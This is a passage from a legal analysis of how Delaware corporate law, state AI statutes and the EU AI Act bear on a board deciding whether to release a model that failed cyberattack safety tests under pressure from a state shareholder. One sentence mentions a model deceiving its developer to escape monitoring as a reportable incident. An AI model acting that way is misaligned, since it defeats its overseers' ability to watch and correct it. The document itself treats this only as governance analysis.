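The wording favours a broad reading. It covers acts as well as transactions, and a benefit need not be financial or even "material", although the legislature used that word when defining a disinterested director. If the release would let the state's cyber command probe a rival's networks two months sooner, the state would gain a military capability that other shareholders would not. A government that wants to announce a national lead at a summit in three weeks, or has promised an ally access by a certain date, is also seeking a benefit that other investors can't have.

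Such a benefit can make it rational for the state to harm its own investment. If an early release led to an attack that cost Halvern a tenth of its $10 billion value, the state would lose $400 million and the other shareholders $600 million. A government that valued the extra eight weeks at $500 million would still gain $100 million overall.

The Court of Chancery accepted a similar argument in May 2026. In *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A*, Laster (2026) found it reasonable to infer that Porsche had sacrificed a small investment in a startup for a larger advantage over its competitors. The decision concerned a director's loyalty rather than section 144, but it shows that a Delaware judge will look for an investor's gains outside the company.

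*Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971) supports the opposite conclusion. Sinclair owned about 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary and, because it needed cash, had the subsidiary pay out more in dividends than it earned. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, regardless of Sinclair's motive, because the minority shareholders received the same dividend per share. Halvern could argue that the same reasoning applies to an early release, because every share gets an equal part of the extra revenue and any loss, whatever the minister hopes to gain.

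The comparison is imperfect because the parent in *Sinclair* wanted cash, and all the shareholders received some, whereas Halvern's other shareholders would get no part of a military capability. Still, *Sinclair* treats self-dealing as a gain "to the exclusion of, and detriment to" the minority, and a court might read the new definition with that in mind.

A broad reading would also be hard to limit. States gain something from nearly everything their companies do, including jobs in a marginal district and a better trade balance. If all these gains counted, judges would have to review hiring plans for entire fairness. The approvals in section 144 also seem designed for bargained transactions, since the directors who approve must be able to negotiate. A release date normally involves no bargaining over price. The other shareholders, at least those who live in the country, also get some of the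 national security benefit, though they get it as residents.

A court would probably look for a specific benefit that depends on launching eight weeks earlier, and prestige alone seems insufficient. Military use would be a strong candidate if the army were waiting for the public release, but a weak one if it could already use the model under a separate contract.

If the release did count, and neither of the approvals in section 144 protected it, the defendants would have to prove entire fairness. Judges look at fair price and at fair dealing, which covers how the decision arose, its timing, and who negotiated and approved it. They would have to adapt the price test to a release, perhaps by considering what Halvern received for taking the risk. A promise by the state to cover losses from misuse would help the directors here. Courts seldom dismiss entire fairness cases early, so even directors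 who would win at trial might have to go through one.

### The two approvals

Section 144(b) lets directors avoid this review through a committee or a shareholder vote. Either one blocks claims for breach of fiduciary duty against the directors and the controlling shareholder. Only deals that take a company private need both.

For a committee's approval to count:

- The board must expressly give the committee authority to negotiate, or oversee negotiations, and to reject the proposal.
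- The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each of them is disinterested.
- All of the members must know the material facts, including what the controlling shareholder stands to gain.
- A majority of the disinterested members must approve the proposal, or recommend it, in good faith and without gross negligence.

For a shareholder vote to count:

- The proposal, as it stands when it goes to the vote, must depend on the approval of the disinterested shareholders.
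- A majority of the votes that they cast must be in favour.
- They must have adequate information, and nobody may have coerced them.

A shareholder vote is a poor way to decide on Halvern's release. A listed company commonly needs a month or two to prepare documents and call a meeting, which would use up much of the eight weeks in dispute. Shareholders must also be informed before they vote, and it would be difficult to tell thousands of investors enough about the failed safeguards without also helping criminals. The board cannot release the model first and hold the vote later, because, as Noreuil and colleagues point out, ratification after the fact is not available when a controlling shareholder is involved.

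A committee can meet tomorrow. Halvern would do better to appoint three members than two, because a court that finds one member was not disinterested can still respect the committee's decision, provided a majority of the members it considers disinterested voted in favour. The committee must be free to say no. If the board asked it only to find the safest way to release on the minister's date, its approval would probably be worthless.

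If the state does not control Halvern, the company may not need these protections. Six of its nine directors are disinterested, so the business judgment rule should then apply to an ordinary board vote. Section 144(a) has separate rules for dealings with directors or organisations they serve, and requires a committee only when most of the board is conflicted. But nobody can be sure how a judge would classify a 40% holder, and Noreuil and colleagues advise boards in doubt to use the protections anyway. Doing so here would take a few days of three directors' time.

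A committee's approval does not protect directors who have been grossly negligent. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the sale of Whole Earth Brands. According to the complaint, its chief executive leaked confidential information to a bidder, his father's company. The board found out and put him on leave. He resigned as chief executive but remained a director, which restored his access to confidential papers, and he kept leaking. The company then told shareholders that he had received nothing.

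In August 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that, on these alleged facts, neither the board's approval nor the shareholders' vote protected the deal. She still dismissed the claims against most of the directors, because their failure looked like carelessness and the company's charter excused them from paying damages for carelessness.

The case arose under section 144(a), but a committee considering a controlling shareholder's proposal must also act in good faith and without gross negligence. If Halvern's committee knew that a nominee was passing its deliberations to the ministry and did nothing, it would be taking a similar risk.

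### Rutledge v. Clearway and the critics

The legislature made these approvals easier to use in order to overturn a 2024 ruling. In *Match Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that a controlling shareholder who received a benefit not shared with other shareholders could get business judgment review only by using both an independent committee and a minority vote. Using just one would only shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff.

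Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the new law. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority owner for an interest in an Idaho wind project. The interest was priced at $107 million, and the purchase eventually closed at $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. Rutledge argued that the law unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies, and that it extinguished a claim he already had.

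The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear claims like Rutledge's, and that the legislature may change the standards that court applies to them. They also upheld the law's application to past transactions, except those already in litigation by February 17, 2025. They did not decide whether Clearway had paid too much.

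Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that opponents had called the law unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware's legal tradition. The ruling rejected the constitutional objection but did not resolve the complaint that the law favours controlling shareholders. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* warned that minority shareholders now have "a much steeper hill to climb". Faruqi & Faruqi's *Dexit Averted* described power shifting away from shareholders who sue and towards boards and the people who control them. Mirvis defended the law as a return to Delaware's older respect for independent approval, and noted that it had caused "no discernible havoc" in its first months.

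The critics' worry is most serious when the state holds 51% of a company. The state then elects the board, the board decides who is disinterested, and as few as two directors can approve the release. The state could remove those directors if they refused. A determined committee can still stop a dangerous release, but section 144 does little to protect its members from removal.

### Which directors are conflicted

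A disinterested director has no material interest in the decision and no material relationship with someone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. An interest can include "the avoidance of a detriment", so if an official threatened to prosecute Halvern's chief executive personally, the chief executive would have an interest that the shareholders did not share. A threat to fine the company would not create a conflict in this sense, because the fine would affect the chief executive and the shareholders alike.

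Halvern's board should also consider whether directors other than the three nominees are conflicted. A director whose consulting firm depends on government contracts may have more to lose by refusing the ministry than a nominee who has retired.

Under section 144(d)(3), the state's nomination of a director is not in itself evidence of a conflict. Mondaq's *Delaware Adopts Significant DGCL Amendments Related to Control Person Transactions* described this as no major departure from earlier case law. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a court will presume that the director is disinterested unless the challenger produces "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary.

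*Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, 2026) describes the first ruling on this presumption, issued in June. Vice Chancellor Will held that many trivial facts together would not overcome it, and that shared board seats and investments with a company's founder were not enough. Two months later, in the Whole Earth case, Will found that a director's old employment by an interested person was too insubstantial to matter, although it had paid more than $12 million over about ten years.

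A serving civil servant has a weaker claim to independence than these directors. When a company has a controlling shareholder, the board must apply the exchange's independence rules as though that shareholder were the company, and those rules do not treat a company's own employees as independent. A ministry official on the board of a company that is 51% state-owned would therefore not get the presumption. If the state does not control Halvern, an official on its board needs to be independent only of Halvern and might get the presumption. But a current salary from the ministry that wants the release looks like the kind of fact that would overcome it.

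### What a nominee owes the company

The Porsche case involved a nominee director who allegedly took instructions from the shareholder that appointed him. Porsche put $2.9 million into Zync, which made in-car entertainment software, and received 5% of its shares, one of three board seats and a list of vetoes. Porsche gave the seat to an employee, Christian Knörle. According to the complaint, Knörle would not approve outside funding without permission from a superior at Porsche, and once postponed a board vote by a day to get instructions. He then said he would vote against a $10 million investment. A second investment also collapsed while he waited for Porsche to decide. Zync ran out of money and shut down.

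On May 29, 2026, Laster refused to dismiss the company's claims against Knörle and Porsche. These are still allegations, and a trial could show that Knörle had good reasons. But if they are true, he owed loyalty to Porsche as its employee and to Zync as its director when the two wanted different things. Under Delaware law, serving a second company does not reduce a director's duty to the first. A director can also breach the duty of loyalty by deliberately preventing the board from acting, so the lack of a formal vote on either investment did not help Knörle.

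Halvern's state nominees may still consult the ministry and consider its concerns, which Laster accepted as legitimate. But a nominee who cannot vote until an official calls back is in much the same position as Knörle, even though Porsche wanted delay and the state wants speed.

### What nominees may tell the state

Zync also alleges that Knörle told its founder a loan from Porsche would follow if she handed over a confidential draft contract with Mercedes, one of Porsche's competitors. She sent it, but the loan never came. Laster found it reasonable to infer that Porsche wanted the document for its own purposes and that Knörle had been disloyal in getting it.

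A nominee may share some information with the shareholder. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Laster recognised that when everyone understands a director to be a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the information the director receives. The board can limit this access by agreement in advance, or by openly forming a committee without the nominee. It can also withhold legal advice from the nominee once the nominee and the company have plainly become opponents.

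Halvern should agree in writing on what its nominees may pass on. They could reasonably tell the ministry that the safety team has asked for eight weeks and explain why in general terms. They should not pass on the board's legal advice on resisting the state or the method for defeating the safeguards, which an intelligence agency might want to use.

Withholding too much information also has dangers, as the British Post Office shows. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, for shortfalls shown by a faulty accounting system called Horizon. From 2012 the government owned the whole company directly and had a representative on its board. In 2015 a minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the new chair, Tim Parker, to look into the sub-postmasters' complaints. Parker commissioned a review from a barrister, Jonathan Swift, who in early 2016 recommended further investigation.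 Parker did not give the review to the full board, after advice from the company's lawyers about keeping it confidential.

The government therefore had a director on the board who did not see an important warning. Halvern's nominees should receive the substance of the safety finding when the other directors do, even if only a few people need the technical details. A ministry that learns how serious the problem is may also stop pressing for the release.

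### When nominees should withdraw

Section 144 does not require a conflicted director to leave the room. Conflicted directors count towards the quorum, and Delaware law lets them continue to act as directors, though at greater risk of liability. A nominee whose only connection with the state is the nomination can normally stay and vote. One who works for the ministry or has received instructions should disclose this, present the state's case, answer questions and leave before the others deliberate. All three nominees should be absent when the board discusses its negotiating position or legal advice about the state.

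Leaving is better than abstaining because a resolution needs a majority of the directors present, unless the charter or bylaws require more. If all nine of Halvern's directors attend and the three nominees abstain, a resolution to wait eight weeks needs five of the remaining six votes, but it needs only four if the nominees leave.

When a director withdraws, the board can also lose a useful opinion. In March 2019, the Post Office's board decided to ask the judge hearing a lawsuit by sub-postmasters to step aside for apparent bias. The government's representative, Tom Cooper, did not vote because it would have looked improper for an official to help remove a judge. The judge refused in April, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in May. Cooper's withdrawal kept the government out of a dispute with the courts, but it also meant that the only shareholder's representative did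 not vote against a serious mistake. Halvern's nominees can reduce this problem by giving the board their reasons in writing before they leave.

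## Legal limits that no shareholder can waive

A committee's approval or a shareholder vote can protect directors who choose between lawful options, but neither can make an unlawful release acceptable. If releasing Halvern's model now would break the law, the directors must refuse, no matter how large the state's stake is or how much the release would earn. They therefore need to know which laws could apply after a failed safety test and how far they can rely on an official's promise to overlook a breach.

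### Knowing illegality

Under section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code, even the broadest charter allows a Delaware company to engage only in a "lawful act or activity". Shareholders can't authorise directors to break the law on the company's behalf, even if all of them agree.

The best-known statement of this rule comes from a case about Massey Energy, a coal company. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) describes the company's conduct before the explosion. In 2005 its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal". In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges over a fire that had killed two miners. Its managers continued to insist that they understood mine safety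 better than the regulators did.

Shareholders sued the directors and officers on Massey's behalf for knowingly failing to make it obey safety laws. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, thought the claims strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply. A minister who sincerely believes the safety rules are too strict is in no better position than Massey's managers were.

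The claims against the Massey directors never went to trial. Strine declined to block the company's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, and the sale closed on June 1, 2011, according to a later opinion published by FindLaw. The right to sue passed to Alpha, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' case for that reason. But the court rejected the argument that shareholders had excused the directors by approving the sale. Reder's *Chancery Court Declares Corwin is not a "Massive Eraser"* reports that the court required "a far more proximate relationship" between the deal and the alleged wrongdoing. A federal jury convicted Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

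Section 102(b)(7) permits the charter clause that protects careless directors but not disloyal ones. The clause also can't cover bad faith, intentional misconduct, "a knowing violation of law" or an improper personal benefit. Officers get less protection, because a charter can't excuse them even for carelessness in a suit on the company's behalf. If Halvern's chief executive were grossly negligent in telling the board that a release was legal, the chief executive could owe the company damages, while outside directors who were just as careless in accepting the advice would owe nothing.

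Strine noted that insurance may not help directors who knew they were breaking the law. The state might offer to cover their losses, but this would create a conflict of interest by giving them a personal benefit that the other shareholders did not share.

A plaintiff must prove that each director knew the action was illegal, which is difficult. This requirement also means directors may act on an honest reading of an unclear law. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on a competent adviser. It would not protect a board that asked three law firms, heard from two that the release was illegal, and had only the third opinion recorded in the minutes.

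Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, treating the fine as a price. But fines can be far smaller than the harm. Massey paid $4.5 million for the earlier fire, while the shareholders' expert put the company's losses from Upper Big Branch and its aftermath at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Delaware rejects the argument, but some other places of incorporation may be less strict. William Moon, a law professor, has called Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens", according to Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*.

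### Three laws that apply to a safety finding

Suppose Halvern had revenue of $1 billion last year and used enough computing power to meet every threshold in the table below. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's law, which copies much of California's. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training.

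| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | The same | Over 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk; the European Commission can designate other models |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of release | The same, plus register and disclose major owners | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure |
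| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general; the Department of Financial Services for registration | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
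| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |

Neither of the two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", with a focus on transparency. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. Both laws require the developer to write its own rules and follow them, so if they bar Halvern from releasing its model, the bar will come from its own safety framework.

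A state owner can bring a smaller developer within these laws, because the revenue test includes the revenue of any "person" who controls the company. New York's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a ministry's revenue probably does not count there, though a state-owned company's might. SB 53 does not define the term. New York also requires a privately held developer to disclose anyone who owns 5% or more, but a listed company has to name only holders of 50% or more, so Halvern would not have to list its 40% state shareholder.

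Halvern's finding may fall outside the American laws. Both cover catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs the model at each step is supervising it, but one who gives it a hospital's network address and leaves it to work alone probably is not. Halvern's lawyers would have to judge whether the failed safeguards make an unsupervised attack foreseeable.

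Halvern also does not have to report a failed test as an incident. SB 53 requires reports of events such as a catastrophic risk that causes actual harm, or a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But if the finding concerns a catastrophic risk, Halvern must publish a summary of it by the day of release. The company may leave out details that would help attackers if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

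SB 53 protects employees responsible for these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to its directors at least quarterly. A director who received such a report would find it hard to claim ignorance. New York's law has no whistleblower protection (Davis Polk, 2026).

The EU law applies more directly to Halvern's problem. Under the Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice, signatories commit to assessing risks that include help with cyberattacks, and to releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A company that hasn't signed must still reduce systemic risks, and releasing a model with safeguards that its own testers had broken would be strong evidence that it had not done so. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Halvern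 could delay its launch in Europe alone, but it would still have to decide what to do elsewhere.

One American fine would cost Halvern at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its value. Directors may not treat the fine as a cost of doing business, even if early release would bring in more, because they are barred from knowingly breaking the law. A shareholder who sued them for a knowing breach could seek whatever the breach had cost the company, including lost customers. The directors' personal liability may therefore exceed the fine.

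### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds Halvern until Congress or a court displaces it. Directors who disregarded it because the president dislikes such laws would be acting as Massey's managers did.

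Congress could displace both state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft in September would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. New York was still preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17 and that developers could already register.

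If Halvern's safety team asked for eight weeks in early December, its preferred release date would fall after the RAISE Act takes effect, while the state's would fall before. Releasing early would avoid New York's publication rules on launch day, but the act also covers models already "operating" in the state, so Halvern would have only a few weeks before the act required it to follow its framework.

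If the shareholder is the US government, an exception in SB 53 matters: the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer. The government could therefore loosen California's rules for Halvern without a new statute, by signing a supply contract with an early delivery date. The RAISE Act has no such exception. If the government controlled Halvern, the directors would also want one of the section 144 approvals for such a contract. However, a contract to supply the army would not normally require a public launch.

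### How a published framework gains legal force

Suppose Halvern promised in its framework not to release a model this useful for cyberattacks until its safeguards had withstood skilled testers, and the safeguards have not. Before 2026, breaking that promise would have had uncertain legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can now be fined.

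This may not apply to every sentence in the framework. SB 53 defines a framework as the developer's protocols for managing catastrophic risks, but Halvern's rule also covers smaller attacks and attacks that people direct, so the company could argue that this part of the rule is voluntary. An attorney general would answer that Halvern published one document under one title and told the public that the company followed all of it. Directors who honestly accepted their lawyers' view would not be knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later disagreed.

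SB 53 separately forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Violating federal securities law can be much more costly. Investors who bought Massey's shares before the explosion sued over its statements about safety, and Alpha settled for $265 million. To win such a case, investors must normally show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Courts usually dismiss claims about vague assurances such as "safety is our priority", but a commitment to complete a particular test before release is much easier to prove false.

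A customer such as a bank could also sue for breach if its contract for access to the model promised compliance with the framework, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers.

All this gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. But a vague framework would give Halvern's directors less help when the minister demands faster deployment. With a precise rule, they can point to a legal obligation that existed before the state's demand.

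### Changing the framework

A board may change its framework, and sometimes should, such as when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing or a new safeguard makes an old one unnecessary. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

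SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. That deadline alone would let Halvern change its rule, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. But if Halvern left the old rule on its website in the meantime, it would be misleading anyone who read it. The risk summary due on release day would also have to describe what Halvern had done to follow its framework, which would be hard to do without mentioning the change.

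If the board has a good reason to change the rule, it can show this by:

- getting the safety team's written opinion, including any objection
- having directors with no tie to the state approve the change
- identifying the new evidence that justifies it
- applying the new rule to later models as well
- publishing it before the release and naming the model it affects

A board that makes a change to fit one release, by contrast, might adopt it three days after the minister's call, lower exactly the standard that the model had failed, and restore the old standard for the next model. Its published justification might discuss international competition at length without mentioning the failed test.

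Neither American statute sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must require, so the release might still comply with both if Halvern openly announced that it had weakened its rule at the government's request. But the directors would still have to show that they had acted for the company rather than for the state, and the timing would be evidence against them. A false justification would be worse, because it could itself be an unlawful statement. Directors of a public benefit corporation face the same limits.

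### When the state that wants speed enforces the rule

Neither the US government nor an EU member state's ministries enforce any of the three laws. As a shareholder, the US government can't promise that California won't sue, and a European government can't make promises on the Commission's behalf. The Senate's draft would change this in the United States. If it passed and the government then bought 40% of Halvern, the same administration could demand a release as a shareholder and decide as the regulator whether to block it.

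An official in that position might offer to waive the rule, promise not to enforce it, or just tell the chair not to worry. Directors should give these assurances very different weight.

A formal waiver makes the release lawful if a statute lets the official grant one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows anyone to excuse a developer from following its framework, so a letter from an attorney general "waiving" that duty would be only a promise not to sue. Where a statute does allow a waiver, directors should check that it comes from the right office, covers the model and the release date, and meets any statutory conditions. A new government can usually revoke a valid waiver for the future, but would find it hard to punish a company for what it did while the waiver was in force. It could still argue that its predecessor had no power to grant the waiver.

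A release that breaks the law remains unlawful even if the government promises not to enforce it. Apple and Google faced this problem in 2025, when a federal law barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for some 170 million American users. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The two companies had already removed the app, and they restored it in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them they would not face penalties. In letters that became public that July, Bondi told companies that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims.

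The attorney general's letters gave Apple and Google as strong a promise not to sue as a company is likely to get, but some legal scholars still doubted that an attorney general could give up such claims. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could sue over a breach in early 2025 until early 2030, a year after Trump's term ends. It would have to persuade a court that the letters did not bind it.

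The promise would reduce the chance of a fine, but Halvern's directors would still be knowingly causing the company to break the law. Their personal risk might be small while the promise held, because the company would have lost little that a shareholder could sue to recover. That risk would grow if a new government brought a case, or if criminals used the model and the victims sued, since no official can waive the victims' claims.

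An official's written opinion that the release is lawful would help the directors more than a promise to ignore a breach, because the opinion is evidence that they believed they were obeying the law. They should still ask their own lawyers, since the official works for a government that wants the release.

A minister's verbal assurance gives very little legal protection, even while the same government is in office. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support prices, under arrangements that federal officials knew about and encouraged. The same administration later prosecuted them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that it did not matter if officials had "winked at" the scheme. Congress had provided a formal way to obtain immunity, and the companies had not used it. Halvern's chair would have even less to rely on after an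 election, when the minister who gave the assurance might be out of office and unwilling to confirm it.

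## Bringing the safety finding to the board and testing it

The duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's central risks and not to ignore what they learn. Without this duty, a board that dreaded a quarrel with its state shareholder would benefit from asking its safety team as little as possible, because directors who never hear about a failed test can't knowingly break a rule that depends on the result.

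### The duty of oversight

The duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over illegal payments to doctors who sent it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement worth very little, because the board had a compliance programme and he thought the directors would probably have won. But he also wrote that directors could be liable if they made no attempt to set up a reporting system, and Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted this view.

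Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, restated the test. Directors act in bad faith if they do either of these:

- completely fail to set up any system for reporting on a central risk or controlling it
- set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't hear about problems that need their attention

Under the second part, courts also hold directors responsible for deliberately ignoring a warning they received. This is bad faith, a form of disloyalty, so the charter clause that protects careless directors does not apply.

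The directors only have to try to set up a system that would catch a disaster. They can design it to suit their business, and a good system may still miss one.

### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its factories into its products, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

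According to the shareholder who sued, managers had known of the risk for years. Inspectors had found dripping condensation and dirty equipment since 2009, and the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The directors heard much better news. The minutes for April 2014 record a brief discussion of plant operations and a "good report" from a Texas environmental regulator, and those for September record that an outside sanitation audit "went well", but they don't mention the positive tests.

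On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials told the company that its samples contained listeria. The board met six days later and did not discuss the finding. The directors first heard about the problem two days after a limited recall began, and they left the response to management. In March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. The company issued a full recall on April 20.

Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, outside audits and regular government inspections, and that managers often briefed them on operations. The Court of Chancery accepted this and dismissed the case, reasoning that the plaintiff was challenging how well a monitoring system worked, not whether one existed.

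The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. Strine pointed out that the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following routine rules, and that managers at any company touch on operations at every board meeting. Food safety was "mission critical" to Blue Bell, and the complaint supported an inference that its board had no system at all for hearing about it. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million.

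An AI developer that earns nearly all its money from its models is in much the same position as a company that sells only ice cream, so a board like Halvern's would find it hard to argue that their safety was a technical matter for managers.

### Boeing

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. On March 10, 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing another 157 people.

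Boeing's shareholders sued the directors over both 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no channel for employees' safety complaints. Managers decided when to tell the board about safety. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the plane was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a threat to Boeing's reputation. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation but put it off until the regulators had finished theirs.

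Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the case could go ahead under both parts of the Caremark test. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and had then ignored the first crash, a clear warning. Boeing had thousands of engineers working on safety and a federal regulator certifying its aircraft, but neither was a way for the board to inform itself. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

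Zurn's point about the regulator matters when a state owns shares. If a government laboratory tests Halvern's model and finds nothing alarming, the ministry will probably tell the board it can stop worrying. The directors should read the results, but they can't use them to replace their own safety team's reports, particularly if the same government wants the release.

### How hard these claims are to win

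Blue Bell and Boeing are exceptions. Most suits accusing directors of failing to oversee a risk fail before the shareholders can question a witness, and Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Strine listed several failed suits, brought after a bank paid $50 million over breaches of money-laundering rules, Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages, and General Motors sold cars with a defect that killed customers. The courts dismissed these claims because each board had some system for hearing about the risk.

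Halvern's directors may have a further defence because criminals, rather than the company, would carry out the attacks. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had compromised its product and used it to enter customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had received no report on cybersecurity for about two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in 2022. He observed that successful oversight claims had involved companies breaking the law, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of a crime.

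This defence is weaker for an AI developer than it was for SolarWinds, because California can now fine a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework. Halvern's failed test therefore also raises a question of legal compliance, which courts applying Caremark take more seriously than ordinary business risk.

Once the directors have the safety finding, they are unlikely to lose under the first part of the test. They would lose under the second only if they deliberately ignored the finding. A board that read it, questioned the safety team for an afternoon and released the model anyway might be making a terrible decision, but it would not have ignored the warning. The shareholders would do better to argue that the directors released the model for the state's benefit.

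### Getting the finding to the directors intact

Suppose Halvern's testers tried 600 times to get the model to write working attack code and succeeded 12 times. The safety team reports that its testers "repeatedly defeated" the safeguards. In a summary for the chief executive, the head of product writes that the safeguards "blocked 98% of attempts". The slide that reaches the board describes them as "performing well, with some edge cases under review". Although nobody has lied, the directors have learned almost nothing. The simplest remedy is a rule that the board gets the safety team's original memo with the summary attached.

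Such memos can also go first to a safety committee of the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want corporate law to require such a committee at AI startups. The committee is much more useful if it can halt a release, because managers then have to persuade it before launch rather than just inform it afterwards.

OpenAI has a committee of this kind. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that let the safety and security committee of its controlling nonprofit order changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, sat on the nonprofit's board but could only observe meetings of the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial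 interests. So if the US government took the 5% stake that the Financial Times reported in July, the directors still could not count a rise in the share price as a reason to release an unsafe model. One weakness is that almost all of the nonprofit's other directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring.

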